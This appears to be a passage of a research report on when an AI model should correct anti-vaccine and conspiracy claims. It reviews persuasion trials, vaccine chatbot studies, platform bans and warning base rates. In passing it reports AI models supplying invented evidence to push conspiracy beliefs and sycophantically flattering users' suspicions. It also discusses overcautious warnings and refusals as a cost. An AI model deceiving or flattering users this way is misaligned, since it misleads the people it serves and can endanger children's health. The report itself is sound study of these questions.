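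Participants rated the misleading version of GPT-4o higher than the correcting one for the strength of its arguments and for telling them something new. As with the Claude conversations that users rated, approval is a poor guide to quality. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, which improved a great deal after they heard the case against a theory but changed little after they heard the case for it. If people come to believe a theory through a chatbot but don't repeat it in public, studies that count posts, like the Twitter research, would miss much of the chatbot's influence.

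The researchers had told the model to persuade, and most assistants have no such instruction, so the rise of about 12 points doesn't predict how an ordinary assistant would affect a user who drifts toward anti-vaccine claims. A sycophantic assistant follows the user's opinion rather than a fixed aim, but if the user already leans toward a conspiracy theory, its replies could look much like those of the model told to persuade.

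### Undoing a false belief

Afterwards, the researchers told the people who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had misled them. A second conversation then rebutted the AI's false claims one by one. In the study with ordinary GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points from its raised level, ending 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant began 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence and fell to 10 percent after the correction.

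This is encouraging for anyone who would rather wait for a false claim before correcting it, but the conditions were unusually good. Participants' belief had risen only minutes earlier, the correcting model had a full transcript of what the other had said, and participants knew they had been in a persuasion experiment. An assistant that had agreed at turn 5 that companies were hiding a cure would have to notice its own mistake and admit it, but the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied suggest that chatbots tend to stay consistent with their earlier messages. The researchers measured belief right after the correction, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

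### Theories in their first days

If new beliefs are easier to change than old ones, AI assistants would have a reason to step in early. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested AI conversations on theories only days old. They ran one experiment with 472 Americans after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants suspected a conspiracy. Some talked to Google's Gemini, which argued against their theory. Others read a list of 15 facts about the event or debated cats versus dogs with Gemini.

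In both experiments, belief fell by about 7 points more among people who discussed their theory than among people who discussed pets. The list of facts lowered belief by only about 1 point. When almost nothing was known about the gunman who shot at Trump, Gemini relied less on facts and more often urged patience, asked questions and recommended credible sources.

The researchers suggest that the beliefs may have been relatively easy to change because they had not yet "hardened", but their results don't establish this. Belief fell by less than the 12 to 17 points recorded for the mostly older theories in the 2024 experiment. That comparison isn't fair, because the experiments used different models, less evidence was available against the new theories, and some participants were only half convinced of them. To find out whether timing matters, researchers would have to randomly assign people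 to be corrected early or late.

Strength of belief isn't a clear guide either. In the Trump experiment it made no measurable difference to the effect, and in the Kirk experiment people who were surer of their theory changed their minds slightly more. If mild beliefs were much easier to correct, the people who were less sure should have changed their minds more.

How much a theory matters to someone may be a better guide. In the 2024 experiment, belief fell by only about 6 points among people who rated their theory most important to their view of the world. This is some reason to correct a belief before it becomes important to a person's worldview. But the finding compares different people, so it doesn't show that a person becomes harder to persuade over time.

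The autism claim also differs from a new theory about a shooting because researchers have studied it for decades, so an assistant has plenty of evidence to answer it with. If a parent has only just heard the claim, the belief is also new. New beliefs that can be answered with plenty of evidence may be the easiest to correct, but none of these experiments tested that.

An assistant may also be wrong about recent events. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, Gemini told people that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data was out of date. An assistant could make a similar mistake at turn 6 by denying that the CDC had changed its statement on vaccines and autism, which would give a parent with the CDC's page open a good reason to stop listening.

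### Does changing one belief change others?

These experiments come closest to a randomised test of the gateway conspiracy hypothesis. In panel surveys, a lasting trait or a passing influence could explain why beliefs change together. In these experiments, the model tries to change a belief held by randomly chosen participants, so any later difference between their other beliefs and those of the remaining participants must come from the conversation.

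In the first study of the 2024 experiment, participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in the theories they hadn't discussed fell by 3.05 points after the model argued against their own theory. It rose by 1.64 points after a neutral conversation, a difference of about 4.7 points. Two months later, average belief was still 2.46 points below its starting level among people whose theory the model had challenged.

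The effect was larger for theories that people believed at the start. Belief in these fell by 9.39 points, compared with 3.32 in the control group, and a difference of about 5 points remained after two months.

Comparing the change in other beliefs with the change in the discussed belief gives a rough measure of the gateway step:

4.7 ÷ 16.8 ≈ 0.28

If the conversation affected other beliefs only by weakening the one under discussion, each point lost on that belief would lower the others by about 0.28 points. The panel surveys suggested an effect of only a few hundredths of a point. The difference is probably so large because the conversation also encouraged critical thinking and included ordinary explanations for suspicious events, and people can apply both to theories that never came up. As in the consensus experiments, the researchers could randomise the conversation but not the belief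 itself. They therefore could not separate the effect of the weakened belief from the conversation's other effects, and 0.28 is more likely to be too high than too low.

The gateway conspiracy hypothesis is about adopting a theory, but the 2024 experiment tested only what happens when people doubt one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested both directions. Belief in theories that the conversation had not covered rose after the model argued for a theory and fell after it argued against one. This analysis was exploratory, not specified in advance, so it deserves less weight than their main results. Scores on a 15-item questionnaire on conspiracist ideation also rose slightly when the model argued for a theory and fell slightly when it argued against one, both with ordinary GPT-4o and with the version told to be accurate.

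This study had no group that talked about a neutral subject. In the 2024 experiment, belief in undiscussed theories rose by 1.64 points after a neutral conversation, so part of any small rise here may come from answering the same questions twice. The arguments could also have raised belief in undiscussed theories, because a claim that officials covered up one crime gives people a reason to distrust officials about other matters, even if they never accept that claim.

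The experiments on unfolding events also tested whether effects carried over to the next crisis, with mixed results. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a second gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. Among the 270 believers who answered a new survey, those who had discussed their theory with Gemini had about half the odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second attempt. The larger Kirk follow-up, with 872 believers and an analysis registered in advance, found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later shooting at a Michigan church. Belief in other popular theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned. Costello, Rabb and colleagues call the evidence for this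 carry-over suggestive and much weaker than the evidence for the immediate effect.

A change in belief may also affect how people feel about the supposed conspirators. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes a trial with 1,224 people who believed antisemitic conspiracy theories. Arguing against the theories reduced belief in them and improved attitudes to Jews among people who had viewed Jews unfavourably.

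In the example conversation, a good answer to the claim about the hidden insomnia cure might also make the user a few points less receptive to other conspiracy theories, though none of these studies isolated the effect on beliefs about vaccines. Agreeing with the claim could have a small opposite effect. Since the effect may depend on the quality of the reasoning rather than the particular belief, an assistant might produce some of it at turn 4 just by explaining how people discovered that companies had hidden trial results.

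### From intentions to vaccinations

The most demanding trial of a vaccine chatbot compared it with the leaflets health services already use. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Each had a child who was old enough for the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers, but who had not had it as far as the parent knew. On average, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

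One group received no message, and another spent at least three minutes reading about 600 words of official material. The other two groups talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The researchers told the model to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. It wrote in its usual style for one group and kept each message to three sentences for the other. The table compares parents' intentions with those of the group that received no message, both on the day and 45 days later. Where the researchers found an effect, the table gives its size in standard deviations.

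| | Same day | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official material | 0.53 | Still higher | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chatbot, short messages | 0.33 | Still higher | No clear effect |

None of the three increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated, but the trial was too small to settle the question. By day 45, only 82 of the 893 parents still answering (about 9 percent) had a vaccinated child. With those numbers, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 8 percentage points or more between two groups, so it would probably have missed a 4-point effect like the one from the Czech doctors' charts. Some parents may also have needed more than 45 days to arrange an appointment.

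Parents who became more willing to accept the HPV vaccine did not become more willing to accept flu or COVID shots, and their general hesitancy about childhood vaccines did not change. Sehgal and colleagues measured intentions and worries rather than conspiracy beliefs, so this doesn't contradict the finding that changes in one conspiracy belief can spread to others. But it suggests that a short conversation about one vaccine is unlikely to change a parent's view of vaccination as a whole.

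Official material did at least as well as a chatbot here, while a list of facts did poorly against theories about the shootings. This may be because parents' worries about a vaccine are fairly predictable, so a good leaflet can answer most of them, whereas conspiracy believers tend to have their own evidence, which a general list doesn't address. The chatbot sessions were also rather like reading a leaflet, since parents wrote about 63 words on average and the chatbot in its usual style wrote about 820.

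Longer access may work better. Hou and colleagues ran a trial through schools in China (Nature Medicine, 2025). According to Sehgal and colleagues, parents who could use a chatbot whenever they liked for two weeks were substantially more likely to schedule or obtain an HPV vaccination for their child than parents who received nothing. The parents chose when to ask and what about, which is closer to how people use an assistant. However, the result counts appointments as well as vaccinations, and a leaflet or a reminder might also have done better than nothing.

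Sehgal and colleagues describe two more trials. In an American trial, a chatbot based on GPT-4 raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a CDC brochure did, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and the researchers measured intentions in the same session. In the other trial, a chatbot increased pneumococcal vaccination among older adults in China. It was a hybrid system built into a health service, so the result is weak evidence of what a general assistant could achieve by talking.

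The parent at turn 6 differs from the people in all of these trials, which concerned either older adults or HPV shots for teenagers. None of the trials selected parents who believed that vaccines cause autism and were thinking of delaying a toddler's shots.

### Can an assistant afford to wait for a false claim?

For changing beliefs, a late correction works well enough that an assistant loses little by answering the questions in turns 1 to 4 as asked. People in the 2024 experiment became less sure of their conspiracy theories even though they had often held them for a long time. The panel surveys also suggest that conspiracy beliefs usually change slowly, so a user is unlikely to become much harder to persuade between turn 1 and turn 6 in one evening.

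This depends on what the assistant does while it waits. If it flatters the user's suspicions at turns 3 to 5, it may strengthen the belief it later has to correct, and no researcher will be there to tell the user that the AI misled them. Waiting is also riskier for behaviour. Sehgal and colleagues found no sign that a short conversation changes whether a child gets vaccinated, so an assistant shouldn't count on reversing a decision a parent has already made. The same evidence gives no reason to think raising vaccines at turn 2 would work better.

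The people in these experiments may also be easier to persuade than a user who drifts from wellness topics to anti-vaccine claims. They were mostly paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss their belief. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study, which included pseudoscientific beliefs about disease, where more than 8,000 people began the survey but only 955 took part in the experiment. Some of the others had given incomplete or vague answers, so not all of them were avoiding an argument.

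Even volunteers sometimes leave when an AI disagrees with them. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit while Gemini was challenging their theory, although that group included about half of all participants. Three people quit the conversation about pets, and none quit the list of facts. In the HPV trial, more parents dropped out of the chatbot groups than the others, and those who dropped out of the trial were slightly more hesitant than those who stayed. A real user can close the chat without losing anything, or open a different chatbot.

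The user who believes at turn 5 that companies and regulators are hiding a cure also has less trust than most people. In the 2024 experiment, the conversations worked better on people who trusted institutions and AI more, so an assistant would probably achieve less with this user than the average result. Costello, Pennycook and Rand did not test people active in conspiracy groups, and they doubt that many firm believers would choose to talk to a chatbot about their theory.

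Most users also choose what to ask. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people in Britain researched political subjects using either a chatbot or a search engine. Telling the chatbot to be persuasive or sycophantic made no difference to the beliefs they formed. An assistant may therefore have less influence, good or bad, over a user who is looking something up than over a volunteer whose belief it was told to change.

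A direct test of how waiting affects vaccination would need a long conversation that starts with a topic such as sleep remedies. Researchers could randomly choose whether the assistant presents the evidence on vaccines before or after autism comes up, then check the vaccination records of participants' children months later.

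## When in a conversation should an assistant step in?

An assistant should correct a false claim about vaccines when the user makes it, and it has little reason to bring up vaccines before then. Until then, it can help most by answering each message accurately and not flattering the user's suspicions. Stepping in earlier would mean warning many people who would never have made the claim, and even a small side effect on them could outweigh the benefit.

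### What the assistant would say at each turn

Designers could have the assistant step in at the wellness topic, at the first conspiracy theory, at the first false vaccine claim, or when several turns show a trend. They could also have it give accurate answers that don't validate false beliefs, without any separate intervention. The table shows how those answers might go in the example conversation and what the other policies would add.

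| Turn | Plain accurate answer | What another policy would add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Magnesium or melatonin | "Melatonin helps some people fall asleep a little sooner. The evidence for magnesium is weaker." | Nothing, unless the policy treats every supplement as a warning sign |
| 2. Herbs and energy healing | "Herbs such as valerian have had mixed results, and some herbs interact with medicines. Energy healing may relax you, but there's no good evidence that it treats insomnia. A type of talking therapy has the best evidence." | Acting on the topic: "People who like natural remedies often come across false claims about vaccines. Vaccines don't cause autism." |
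| 3. Drug company profits | "Companies do earn money from sleeping pills, though many are now cheap generics. It's reasonable to ask your doctor about therapy first." | Nothing |
| 4. Hidden trial results | "Some companies have hidden trials that went badly. Researchers and court cases exposed several of them, and many countries now make companies register trials in advance." | Acting on the trend: "We've gone from sleep remedies to hidden evidence. Let's keep what particular companies did apart from what people suspect about the whole industry." |
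| 5. The suppressed cure | "I don't know of any evidence for that. Shops openly sell magnesium and herbal sleep remedies, and medical guidelines recommend therapy ahead of pills." | Acting on the first conspiracy theory: "Believing in one secret plot can make others seem more likely, so be careful with similar claims, including ones about vaccines." |
| 6. Vaccines and autism | "Vaccines don't cause autism," followed by the evidence | Acting on the claim: nothing more, because the correction is the intervention |

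At turn 6, the assistant might continue: "Studies of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine have followed hundreds of thousands of children, and those who had it were no more likely to be autistic. You may see the CDC suggest otherwise on its website. The agency changed its wording in November 2025, but the government's research since then hasn't produced evidence of a link. Putting off the shots would leave your child unprotected for longer. What has worried you about them?" The closing question matters because the parent may be afraid for a reason unrelated to autism.

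The plain answers already include a correction at turn 5, because the claim about the cure is specific enough to check. An assistant that only watches for vaccine claims might instead tell the user at turn 5 that they are right to be suspicious, and it would still be following its policy. Waiting for a vaccine claim is a good policy only if the assistant also answers the earlier turns well.

The extra sentence at turn 2 answers a question the user didn't ask. A user who asked about herbs and had never heard that vaccines might cause autism would learn of the idea from the assistant. The addition at turn 5 has a similar problem, and it relies on the gateway conspiracy hypothesis, for which the panel surveys found at most a very small effect. The comment at turn 4 is more useful, but most of its value is already in the plain answer, which says only what some companies did. The comment adds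 a remark about the user's own behaviour, which some people would find helpful and others creepy.

### Reasons to act early

Greve and colleagues argue for early correction because people may be more open to it before their beliefs harden. A better reason is that the user may leave before an assistant that waits has stepped in. A parent who closes the chat after turn 4 might hear from a friend the next week that vaccines cause autism, and might cancel the child's appointment without asking an assistant.

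Another reason to step in early is that chatbots tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies. An assistant that has sympathised with the user's distrust for three turns may be less likely to disagree at turn 6.

These arguments give more reason to think that early answers matter than that the assistant should raise vaccines early. A good answer at turn 4 keeps the assistant from drifting and gives even a user who then leaves an example of how to tell a documented scandal from a suspicion. There is less reason to think that a sentence about vaccines at that point would protect the user against the friend's claim. When researchers showed people a consensus message before vaccine misinformation, it made no difference in the full sample. The experiments on new conspiracy theories also haven't established that new beliefs are easier to change.

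### Reasons to wait

Most people who talk to an assistant about wellness will never make an anti-vaccine claim, because most people who use complementary approaches don't refuse vaccines. When someone does make one, the assistant can reply within seconds, which is a large advantage over a health agency or a social media company. A health agency, for example, may learn of a parent's doubts only after the child has missed an appointment. The assistant also receives the claim in the parent's own words, often with the reason for it.

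By turn 6 the user has also made a claim that the assistant can correct. Conversations in which an AI responded to the evidence people gave for their conspiracy beliefs weakened those beliefs, even long-held ones. At turn 2 the user has given no such evidence, so the assistant would have to guess which of many vaccine worries the user might later have.

If the parent has already decided, waiting until turn 6 to offer a correction may be too late for this appointment. But the parent probably decided outside the conversation, possibly before turn 1.

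### How often a warning would be wrong

Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 conversations about wellness, and 1 percent of them eventually reach an anti-vaccine claim. A detector that reads only the early turns flags 80 percent of those conversations and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how often wellness conversations lead to such claims. The second column of figures uses a base rate of 2.5 percent instead.

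| | 1% reach a claim | 2.5% reach a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that reach a claim | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 99,000 | 97,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7% | 17% |
| Wrong flags for each right one | 12.4 | 4.9 |

At the lower base rate, more than nine in ten flags from a detector that sounds accurate would therefore be wrong. Making it more sensitive would hardly help, because even if it caught all 10,000 conversations, only 9 percent of its flags would be right. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, with sensitivity unchanged, would make 45 percent of them right.

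Using the higher base rate is one way to account for users who leave early. If 1 percent of users make the claim to the assistant and another 1.5 percent come to believe it elsewhere, an early warning could help 2.5 percent of users. Even at that rate, more than four in five flags would be wrong.

An interest in alternative medicine would make a much worse detector than the invented one. Given the correlation Bryden and colleagues found, flagging the third of people keenest on complementary medicine would catch about 70 percent of those who reject vaccines, but also about 31 percent of everyone else. If 1 percent of people reject vaccines, only about 2 percent of those flagged would be among them. Even that would require the assistant to know exactly how keen each person is, when it has seen only a question about herbs.

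Watching for a trend should do better because it uses more of the conversation, but its advantage is easy to overestimate. Suppose remarks like the one in turn 3 and complaints like the one in turn 4 are each three times as common among users who will go on to make the claim. If the two signs were independent, seeing both would multiply the odds by nine and raise the probability from 1 percent to about 8 percent. But both may express the same distrust of drug companies. If the second adds no information, the probability rises only to about 3 percent. A detector that treats every suspicious remark as independent evidence will greatly overestimate the probability by turn 5.

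### When acting early would pay

The benefit that matters is what an early intervention achieves beyond a correction at turn 6. Early action pays only if that added benefit exceeds the cost of the needless interventions:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

p is the share of flags that are correct, B is the added benefit for a user who would have gone on to make the claim, and C is the harm of intervening with a user who would not have. With the first detector, B must be more than 12 times C. A policy that responds to the wellness topic alone flags all 1,000,000 conversations, so B must be more than 99 times C.

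Suppose a correction at turn 6 persuades 20 parents in a hundred to keep the appointment, and an earlier intervention would persuade 22. Across the 8,000 correct flags, acting early would persuade 160 more parents. It would also interrupt 99,000 people needlessly, or about 620 for each extra parent persuaded. If each interruption takes five seconds to read, those 620 people would spend less than an hour in total, and most people would consider that worthwhile.

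The answer changes if the warning has even a slight side effect. If one in 200 of those 99,000 people became unwilling to vaccinate because the assistant had treated them with suspicion or introduced them to the autism claim, the policy would lose 495 willing parents and gain 160. The policy breaks even if the warning puts off about one person in 620. An experiment would need tens of thousands of participants to detect an effect that small, so a company could easily run a harmful policy without noticing.

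### What needless warnings cost

The best evidence on side effects comes from experiments in 2022 with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Researchers showed them mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, advice on judging the news, or reports about the spread of misinformation. Participants then rated the accuracy of true and false statements on a scale from 1 to 4.

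In the United States, fact-checks lowered belief in the false statements by a little over a third of a point. But most of the messages also lowered belief in the true statements, by about a tenth of a point. The pattern was similar in Poland, but the effects in Hong Kong were too small to be clear. Only the fact-checks, and only in the United States, made people better at telling true statements from false ones. People meet far more true information than false, so the harm from a small rise in general suspicion could outweigh the benefit of a larger fall in belief in falsehoods.

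This is a reason to correct particular claims rather than warn people that a subject is full of misinformation. The reason isn't strong, because the statements were about politics and the American effects had disappeared a week later. Still, a user who asks about herbs and is told that natural health is full of lies might become more suspicious of everything, including the assistant's advice on sleep.

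Morrin, writing about mental health, warns that users may disengage if safety measures interrupt too often or seem intrusive and rigid. Morrin also criticizes chatbots that abruptly end a conversation when a risky subject comes up. Psychotherapy that ends early tends to have worse results, and people who call crisis lines often improve during the call. A parent who wants to discuss autism is in a very different position from someone in a crisis, but the parent can also go elsewhere. If the assistant refuses to continue at turn 6, the parent may turn to a source that agrees with them.

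OpenAI treats unnecessary warnings as a fault. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), a March update reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. That feedback shows that people notice caveats, but it doesn't prove the caveats were useless, because users also like flattery.

### When platforms restricted a whole subject

The image-sharing site Pinterest has tried one of the strictest topic-level measures. According to The Guardian's *Pinterest’s new vaccine search will offer something rare on social media*, the company found in 2018 that many health searches were returning misinformation. It stopped showing any results for terms such as "vaccines" and "cancer cure", and told users to contact a healthcare provider. The following year it restored results for 200 vaccine-related terms, but showed only material from major public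 health organisations, without advertisements, comments or recommendations.

*HPV Vaccine Searches on Pinterest* (Guidry, Vraga and colleagues, 2020) compared 500 posts from before the changes with 500 from afterwards. Most of the earlier posts leaned toward scepticism. The later ones emphasised the benefits of vaccination much more, and more came from government or medical accounts. But a smaller proportion of the results related to HPV, and the researchers warn of a possible information vacuum. The study did not measure users' beliefs.

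Even Pinterest's ban on vaccine searches was narrower than a policy of stepping in on wellness topics would be. Pinterest had evidence that those searches were returning bad results, whereas an assistant writes its own answers and can make them accurate. An assistant that refused to discuss vaccines would recreate the information vacuum where it is best able to fill it.

Pinterest's list of approved sources has also become less reliable. It included the CDC, an obvious choice in 2019, but a service still using that list would now show parents the agency's revised statement on autism as authoritative. An assistant that answers with evidence is less exposed to this problem than one that only refers users to an official website.

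In December 2020, Facebook announced that it would remove false claims about COVID vaccines, and two months later it extended the policy to vaccines in general. It also acted against accounts that repeated false claims. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) followed 216 pages and 100 groups that mainly discussed vaccines, and compared their activity with what earlier trends predicted.

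By February 2022, 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages and 12 of the 102 pro-vaccine pages had disappeared. Posts on anti-vaccine pages fell to about half the expected number, and posts in anti-vaccine groups to about a third. But engagement, which counts shares, comments, likes and other reactions, did not clearly fall on the anti-vaccine pages, and in the groups it was 33 percent higher than expected. A larger share of posts on the remaining pages were about severe side effects and alternative medicine. Links to less moderated platforms such as Rumble and Gab became roughly three times as common.

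Broniatowski and colleagues think that demand for anti-vaccine material survived and that Facebook's design made it easy for users to find what was left. They can't say what would have happened without Facebook's policy because they had no comparable platform that lacked one. The pandemic was also at its height, giving people more reasons than ever to argue about vaccines, although comparing anti-vaccine pages with pro-vaccine ones partly accounts for this.

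Data from Twitter provide some evidence that restrictions can limit anti-vaccine posts. The company stopped enforcing its COVID misinformation policy on 23 November 2022. *Auditing the impact of social media’s policy shift on anti-vaccine discourse* counted 5,896 vaccine tweets in the week before that date and 7,562 in the week after. This 28 percent rise came largely from anti-vaccine tweets, and most of the growth was in retweets. However, the comparison covers only two weeks, and Twitter had changed owners a month earlier, so the policy change may not have been the only cause.

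The main lesson from Facebook for an assistant is that removing content doesn't make people stop wanting it. A user who can't get an answer about vaccines from one chatbot can ask another, or follow a link to an unmoderated site. A correction at least leaves the person with an answer. None of these platforms tested that kind of correction, because removing a post is very different from replying to the person who wrote it.

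### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's published rules favour the plain answers over an early warning. The company updated its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty, minimising harm and "human agency" among the Spec's values. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

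OpenAI warns in its updated Model Spec that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI wrote this about people's intentions, and its example is an angry email that the sender might regret. The same reasoning would count against treating a user at turn 2 as a future vaccine refuser.

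OpenAI's rules give the assistant good reason to speak up at turn 6. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. In August, OpenAI had also clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. Under its October 2025 guidance on delusions and mania, the model should acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas, an approach that would suit a frightened parent just as well.

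Other values besides respect for the user's choices apply at turn 6, because the person at risk is a two-year-old. Under the Spec, models are meant to consider foreseeable consequences and the circumstances of everyone affected. An assistant can respect the parent's right to decide and still say clearly that a delay would put the child at risk.

Anthropic takes a different approach in its published constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as emphasising character and virtue. An outsider can check fairly easily whether a model follows a rule against flattery. Checking whether it has good character is harder, but good character might be more useful in a conversation that no rule anticipated. We can't tell from this difference which company's assistant would answer the six turns better.

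Published rules are also a poor guide to what models do. According to Constantin, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Someone has to run the conversation to find out how an assistant behaves at turn 5.

### Following a user from one conversation to the next

The six turns take place in one evening, but drift might take months. To detect such slow drift, an assistant would have to remember that the user asked about magnesium in March and complained about drug companies in April, and then infer their view of vaccines. This is a much more serious intrusion than rereading the current conversation, because the assistant would be keeping a record of a belief that the user may not hold and has never mentioned.

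The invented detector would mistakenly give 99,000 people in a million such a record. Some would be people who share an account with a partner or were asking for a friend. European data protection law has stricter rules for data about people's health and their political or philosophical beliefs, and a score for vaccine refusal could reveal either. People who suspected an assistant was scoring them might also stop telling it about their worries, so it couldn't answer them.

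OpenAI wants its models to use past conversations. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its new guidance, models should adjust to what they know about a user without overgeneralising or revealing private information, and should work the information in silently or naturally where possible. Using it silently makes sense when the assistant remembers that someone is a vegetarian, but is harder to defend when the assistant has inferred that someone is drifting toward conspiracy theories, because a user who doesn't know about the inference can't correct it.

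The inference may also be wrong for reasons that more data won't fix. Morrin notes that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. For research that links chat logs to health records, Morrin recommends informed consent, anonymisation, strict limits on access and minimal data collection. A company that quietly scored its users' conversations would be doing something similar without asking them.

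The assistant would gain very little from remembering a user's earlier questions. If the user says in May that vaccines cause autism, the assistant can correct the claim without knowing what they asked in March. A stored note about their distrust might even weaken the correction by making the assistant more agreeable. Some memories would help. If a parent asks the assistant to remember a child's allergy, the note improves its answers about vaccines, and the parent knows it is there.
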